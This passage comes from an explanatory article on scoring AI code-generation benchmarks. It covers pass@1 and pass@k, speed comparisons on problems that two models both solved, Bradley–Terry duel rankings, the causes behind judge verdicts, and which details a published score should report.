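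A smaller difference in correctness can also reverse a ranking. *FasterPy* reports the speedup of rewritten programs over the originals, counting only correct programs. With the paper's method, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had a slightly higher speedup than CodeLlama-7B (1.81 to 1.79). But only 39% of all Qwen's rewritten programs were both correct and at least 10% faster than the originals, compared with 50% of CodeLlama's.

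Gong and colleagues report both versions of their logarithmic score. When failures count as 0, GPT-5.4 ranks first of 16 models with 48.0%, and Kimi-K2.5 ranks eighth with 29.6%. On solved tasks only, Kimi-K2.5 ranks first with 73.6%, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 71.7%. Kimi-K2.5 solved 40% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 67%, so we cannot tell from these figures alone whether Kimi-K2.5 writes faster code or solved tasks on which a high score is easier to get.

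### Comparing models on problems both solve

The remedy is to compare two models only on problems that both have solved. Rua and colleagues do this with duels. When two models have accepted programs for the same problem in the same language, the faster program wins, and a tie gives each model half a win. Rua and colleagues report failures separately as pass@1, because any time penalty for a failed program would be arbitrary. X and Y duel only on the easy problem, and X wins.

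They turn the duels into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives every competitor a positive number called its strength, and assumes that

chance that i beats j = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the strengths. A competitor with strength 3 would beat one with strength 1 in 75% of duels. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most likely. The Elo formula is the same model on a different scale, with a strength of 10^(r/400) for a rating of r.

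Rua and colleagues use the strengths to calculate each model's average chance of beating another model. On the LeetCode problems, this chance ranged from 62% for gpt-6-astra to 39% for grok-4.6 and claude-opus-4-8.

The share of duels a model wins doesn't reflect how much faster or slower its programs are. Suppose one model wins 60 of 100 duels by 5% and loses the other 40 by a factor of three. Its chance of winning is 60%, but its programs take about 1.5 times as long as the other model's on (geometric) average. Rua and colleagues therefore also divide one model's time by the other's on every shared problem and report the geometric mean of the ratios.

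OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini may be a real example of the problem with X and Y. On the LeetCode problems it solved, its programs took on average 1.90 times as long as the references, the second-best figure after gpt-6-astra's 1.73. Yet its chance of winning a duel was only 47%, ninth among the 13 models. It also had the lowest pass@1, at 88.5% overall, with 99% on easy problems and 73% on hard ones.

The direct comparison with gpt-6-astra is better evidence than the low chance of winning, because a model can lose many duels narrowly and win others by a wide margin. Going by the two averages, gpt-5.4-mini's programs take 1.10 times as long (1.90 / 1.73), but on the problems both models solved they took 1.23 times as long. Since gpt-6-astra solved nearly everything, it must have averaged about 1.54 on the problems that gpt-5.4-mini solved (1.90 / 1.23) and roughly 4 on those that gpt-5.4-mini failed.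 Only gpt-6-astra's average includes these high ratios. Another small model, gpt-5.6-luna, had a worse average of 2.10, but its programs also took 1.23 times as long as gpt-6-astra's on the problems both solved.

Comparing models only on tasks they have all solved discards information, mostly about hard problems. When Gong and colleagues did this for six models, only 131 of the 1,000 tasks were left. If the models' successes had been independent, only about 21 would have been left, so most of the 131 are probably easy tasks that nearly any model can solve. Kimi-K2.5 still led GPT-5.4 on them, by 76.7% to 73.5%, and Gong and colleagues conclude that Kimi-K2.5's high score does not come from a favourable selection of tasks. That conclusion is reasonable for these 131 tasks, but the results provide little evidence about speed on harder ones.

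Comparing models in pairs keeps more problems than using only those that every model solved. When Gong and colleagues did this for the same six models, counting a win only if a program was at least 10% faster, GPT-5.4 won 42.9% of its comparisons and lost 25.2%, while Kimi-K2.5 won 39.5% and lost 23.1%. Kimi-K2.5's lead over GPT-5.4 therefore depends on the comparison method.

However, each pair of models then has its own set of shared problems. The Bradley–Terry model adjusts for the strength of a model's opponents but not for the difficulty of the problems. If most programs for easy problems are about equally fast, a model that solves only those will tie most of its duels and end up near 50%.

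Small shared sets also make the results uncertain. On PerfArena's ten heavier programs, gpt-5.4-mini solved only 24 of 70 combinations of problem and language. Its chance of winning a duel was 31%, but Rua and colleagues still listed it among the joint leaders because there were too few shared problems to distinguish it reliably from gpt-6-astra. A speed ranking based on shared problems should report the number of problems behind each comparison and every model's acceptance rate on the full set.

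## Reading the three scores together

A different model can rank first in each column of a results table. The four models below are invented, but their score patterns all occur in real results. Each model wrote eight programs for every problem. The last column compares the running time of each model's accepted programs with that of a reference solution.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | Average pass rate | Time relative to reference |
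|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 56% | 85% | 1.6 |
| Q | 60% | 68% | 66% | 3.0 |
| R | 30% | 35% | 37% | 1.1 |
| S | 35% | 75% | 61% | 1.7 |

P leads on average pass rate, Q on pass@1, R on speed and S on pass@8. P's lead over Q in average pass rate comes entirely from programs that the judge rejected, which partly explains why the two models rank in the opposite order on pass@1. Accepted programs contribute 50 points to P's average and 60 to Q's, while rejected programs contribute 35 to P's and 6 to Q's. P's rejected programs therefore pass 70% of their tests on average (35/50), and Q's pass 15% (6/40).

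The scores alone do not show why those programs failed. The next table lists likely causes for each kind of disagreement, with a check that helps tell them apart.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| High pass rate, low acceptance | Corner-case bugs; brute force that times out; answers that are easy to guess | List the verdict and input size for every failed test, and score a program that always prints the most common answer |
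| High acceptance, slow programs | A sound algorithm with wasteful code; a slow algorithm that small tests fail to catch | Time the programs on inputs that double in size, up to the largest allowed |
| Fast programs, low acceptance | The model solves mainly easy problems; some programs take shortcuts | Compare running times only on problems that both models solved, and read the fastest programs |
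| High pass@k, low pass@1 | Random slips in a method the model knows; varied guesses, one of which passes | Run the accepted programs on stronger tests, and see whether the rejected ones use the same algorithm |

If P's rejected programs time out on the largest inputs, they are probably brute-force programs like A. If they print wrong answers on both short and long inputs, they probably contain bugs like B's. A high pass rate does not favour bugs over brute force as the explanation, because on 36.5% of the problems that Li, Liu and colleagues examined, a fundamentally wrong program passed more tests than any repairable one.

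Interpreting Q's results requires knowing how its programs' running times grow with input size. In the pair problem, doubling the list from 100,000 to 200,000 numbers roughly doubles the time for C and D but quadruples it for A. If the times of Q's programs grow like A's, some of Q's acceptances may be slow positives, but if they grow like C's, the code is only wasteful.

R resembles gpt-5.4-mini in PerfArena, whose average time looked good partly because that average excluded many hard problems. The judge rejected 80 of the model's LeetCode programs, and Rua and colleagues report that 62 of these were for hard problems.

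If S had a 35% chance of success on every problem, it would solve 97% of them within eight attempts. It solves only 75%, so its chances must vary widely between problems. Some of its extra successes may also come from guessing. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the rating of OpenAI's o4-mini at the medium reasoning setting rose from 1,793 with one attempt to 2,334 with ten. Three of the five topics with the largest gains were game theory, greedy algorithms and case work, where a contestant can often guess the right pattern without proving it. If the tests are weak, some of these guesses may be false positives.

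### From verdict to cause

Verdict counts are the cheapest evidence about causes, because the judge produces them anyway. But each verdict can have several causes.

A timeout can come from a slow algorithm, a slow language or a loop that never ends. A program with an endless loop often hangs even on a tiny input, whereas program A finishes on short lists. Translating a program into C++ can show whether the language is the cause. Even if C++ made program A 51 times as fast, it would still need about 40 seconds for 200,000 numbers.

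Raising the time limit is easier than translating the program, but the result is harder to interpret. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* includes NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on all large inputs. A time limit ten times as long raised the models' acceptance rate on these problems only from 28.5% to 31.9%, and the paper concludes that most failures were not caused by the time limit. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because many programs could still have been far too slow for the longer limit. With 20 seconds instead of 2, A could handle lists of about 20,000 numbers, still far short of 200,000, and a program that tries every subset of its input could handle only about three more items. The small rise shows only that few programs were close to the original limit.

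A wrong answer can come from a wrong approach or a small coding mistake. B prints wrong answers because one line is in the wrong place. A program that crosses out both numbers as soon as it has paired them would get the same verdict, but it solves a different problem, in which each number may belong to only one pair.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM-based Competitive Program Generation* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this verdict can leave unexplained. DeepSeek-R1 wrote one program for each of 80 problems from regional contests. The judge accepted only 5, and 63 of the 75 failures were wrong answers. Two experienced contestants then traced the errors. If a program seemed to contain several, they corrected it until the judge accepted it, then put the suspected errors back step by step to find which ones made it fail.

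Wrong algorithms made up 12.4% of the errors, misunderstood requirements 10.6%, mishandled edge cases 8.7% and off-by-one errors 6.8%. One program can contain several errors, so these are not shares of programs. Another 36.7% of errors were specific to particular types of algorithm. These include both unjustified greedy choices and forgetting to mark part of a graph as visited, so the figures do not cleanly separate wrong ideas from slips.

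Wei and colleagues also tried to repair the programs, first by discussing the errors with the model and then by giving it more information about the problem. The judge eventually accepted solutions to 33 of the 63 problems with wrong answers, 2 of the 5 with timeouts and 6 of the 7 with compile errors.

Compile and runtime errors may have little to do with programming skill. When Jha and Jha told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write a plan and a proof before its program, its compile errors rose from 9 to 31. They attribute the rise to formatting mistakes in the longer responses, some of which were also cut off at a limit of 2,048 tokens (word fragments). In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, runtime errors from malformed or truncated code account for about a fifth of the failures on NP-complete problems. When many such errors appear, it helps to inspect the raw responses and raise the output limit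 before drawing conclusions about the model.

Another check is to ask for the same program in a different language. Rua and colleagues' figures for their LeetCode problems imply 289 rejected programs. For 247 of these (85%), the same model solved the same problem in at least one of the other six languages, so the models could usually find a suitable algorithm. The language may not have caused the failures, though, because a second attempt in the same language might also have succeeded.

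### Wrong ideas and faulty code

*LiveCodeBench Pro* makes the most direct comparison between models and people, using 125 rejected submissions by OpenAI's o3-mini and 125 by human contestants with similar ratings. Programmers with olympiad medals recorded the verdict for each submission, decided whether the failure came from the idea or the implementation, and noted whether the program failed the examples in the problem statement.

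The model made 34 more errors in algorithm logic than the humans and 25 fewer in implementation logic. It also failed the printed examples in 45 more submissions. With 125 submissions in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 15, so these differences are probably real. Only human submissions contained mistakes in input and output format or in setting initial values.

However, these counts measure each error type's share of failures, not how often it occurs across all programs. Suppose a model and a person each make coding errors in 10 of 100 programs, but the model chooses a wrong algorithm in 30 others and the person in 10 others. Coding errors would then cause a quarter of the model's failures and half of the person's, even though both make them equally often.

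Unlike o3-mini, the humans could also run their programs on the examples before submitting. They would have caught some of their wrong algorithms this way, so those programs never entered the sample.

The classification covers only this model, which the main text calls o3-mini and the appendix calls o3-mini-high. The team's informal checks suggested that most other models had the same weakness. But the evidence dates from June 2025, when every model the team tested failed all of the hardest problems, and the systems that have since won programming contests may fail in different ways.

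In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) separated the two abilities by testing 19 models on 83 contest problems under three conditions. In the first, the model saw only the problem. In the second, it wrote an editorial (an explanation of the algorithm) and then a program based on it. In the third, it received an editorial written by the problem's setter or tester. The table shows pass@1 for four of the models and the average for all 19.

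| Model | Problem only | Own editorial | Expert editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 45.8% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.0% | 2.4% | 15.7% |
| Average of 19 models | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |

With the expert editorial, GPT-5's failures fell from 27 to 14 and Gemini's from 47 to 23, so about half of these models' failures came from not finding the algorithm. Llama's failures fell only from 78 to 70, which suggests that a weak model often fails even when it is given the algorithm.

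Hadhoud and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to implementation. The number of these failures is better read as an upper limit on implementation failures, because an editorial can leave out details and a model can misunderstand it. DeepSeek-R1 solved two more problems with its own editorials than with the experts'. Such a small difference may be due to chance, but it is a reason to doubt that an expert editorial removes every difficulty except coding.

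Wrong answers were the most common failure for nearly all the models. Timeouts were unusually common for some of the stronger ones, especially the Claude models, and the paper suggests that the solutions that timed out often took a plausible approach but missed a necessary optimisation. Misreading the problem seems to have been rare. An expert examined 22 editorials by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and found a serious misunderstanding in only one.

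These results are compatible with the medallists' classification, since a model can make fewer coding errors than people of similar strength and still fail many problems because of the errors it does make.

### Results by topic and difficulty

A breakdown by topic might show which algorithms a model has yet to master. Jha and Jha selected 315 Codeforces problems, 15 for each combination of seven topics and three levels of difficulty. They gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 one attempt at each. These are the acceptance rates when the models had to write a plan first:

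| Difficulty rating | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 800–1400 | 61.9% | 91.4% |
| 1401–1900 | 39.0% | 70.5% |
| 1901–3500 | 9.5% | 28.6% |
| All problems | 36.8% | 63.5% |

Results clearly get worse as problems get harder, but they don't clearly differ by topic. GPT-4o did worst on greedy algorithms (28.9%) and best on data structures and implementation (42.2% each). Each topic had 45 problems, so this is a gap of six problems, which could easily be due to chance. Claude's results ranged from 60.0% to 68.9%, a gap of four problems.

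"Accepted" is also a weak standard here, because the judge used at most three public tests per problem. Jha and Jha acknowledge that these tests help explain why almost no solutions timed out, and that full tests would probably lower both models' acceptance rates. The effect may also differ by topic, since brute force is more likely to pass small tests when the main challenge is finding a faster algorithm, as in many problems about binary search or data structures.

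Even with strong tests, acceptance rates can misrank a model's performance across topics if some topics have harder problems. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, o4-mini-high solved 75% of problems that use two pointers, a simple way of scanning a list, but only 37% of those that use segment trees, a more advanced data structure. The problems' average difficulty ratings were 1,777 and 2,629. After adjusting for difficulty, the model's own ratings were 1,923 on two pointers and 2,495 on segment trees, so it was stronger on segment trees despite solving a smaller share of those problems. Jha and Jha's three levels reduce this bias but do not remove it, because the top level alone spans 1,600 points.

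### Whether accurate models write faster programs

PerfArena's results show that a high acceptance rate may be a poor guide to speed. On the LeetCode problems, the 13 models had pass@1 scores between 88.5% and 99.7% across seven languages, but their average running times differed by a factor of up to 1.6. GPT-5.5 and grok-4.6 both had a pass@1 of 98.4%, but the average chance of writing the faster program in a direct comparison was 49% for GPT-5.5 and 39% for grok-4.6.

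Across all 13 models, Rua and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.59 between pass@1 and this chance of winning. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would arise only about 4% of the time. But the team tested four such correlations, for running time and energy use on two sets of problems, and this one was no longer significant after Holm's correction for multiple tests.

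Accuracy and speed may still be related. With 13 models, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.05 to 0.86, so the true correlation could be negligible or very strong. If it were 0.5, a test on 13 models would miss it more than half the time, even without the correction.

The correlation between accuracy and speed also depends heavily on a few models. The top three for both are gpt-6-astra, claude-opus-5-5 and gpt-5.6-sol, and the correlation among the other ten, calculated from the published figures, is only about 0.1. Leaving out only grok-4.6, which is accurate but slow, raises the correlation among the remaining 12 to 0.76. Small differences could also change the accuracy ranking, since five models score between 98.0% and 98.7%, a range of about five programs out of 693.

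On the ten heavier programs, Pass@1 varied much more, from 31.4% to 100%, but its correlation with speed was again 0.59 and again not statistically significant after correction. This is not independent confirmation, because the models were the same.

A speed ranking from one language may not hold in another. Among the 13 models, gemini-3.8-flash ranked second for speed in C++ but tenth in Python.

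*How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* compares prompts instead of models. GPT-5.5 wrote nine programs for each combination of nine prompt styles and five tasks, 405 in all. Accuracy was the points scored on three IOI tasks, and speed was the largest input a program could handle in one second on the other two tasks. Across prompt styles, average accuracy and average speed had a correlation of −0.17.

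With only nine styles, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.75 to 0.55. Accuracy and speed were also measured on different tasks, so even a precise estimate would not show whether correct programs tend to be fast.

The study is more useful as an example of how the treatment of failures affects a speed score. One task was to divide a list of numbers into two groups with sums as close as possible. Four of the nine prompt styles had one failed run each, which scored 0 and put those styles in the bottom four places by average score. Without the failed runs, they take the top four places. The shortest prompt's average, for instance, rises from 80.3 to 90.3 points.

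The order of grading may have affected this task as well. A laptop without a fan ran the programs in a fixed order, and those graded later tended to score lower, perhaps because the laptop had heated up. The paper therefore treats the differences between styles on this task as tentative.

### What to report

A published score should come with enough detail for readers to make these checks. The right-hand column shows what that detail would be for the four programs in the pair problem.

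| Item | What to state | Pair problem |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Their source, the number per problem, the largest input, and how often they misjudge known programs | Ten invented tests, three of them with lists of 200,000 numbers |
| Time limits | The limit per test, the machine, and any difference from the contest's own limits | 2 seconds per test |
| Language | The language and version, and any extra time for slower languages | Python, no extra time |
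| Samples | The number per problem, the sampling settings, and any tools or feedback | Four samples, no feedback |
| Failures | For each score, whether failed programs count as 0 or drop out | 0 for acceptance and pass rate; left out of running times |
| Verdicts | The count of each verdict, by difficulty if possible, and the rule for programs that fail in several ways | 2 accepted, 1 wrong answer, 1 time limit exceeded |
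| Uncertainty | The number of problems, a confidence interval for each score, and the number of shared problems behind each speed comparison | One problem, so no estimate of how scores vary between problems |

Publishing every program with its result and running time on each test is even better, because readers can then recalculate the scores under different rules. For the prompt-style study, they could compare the styles with and without failed runs on both speed tasks, and retime the programs in random order on another machine.
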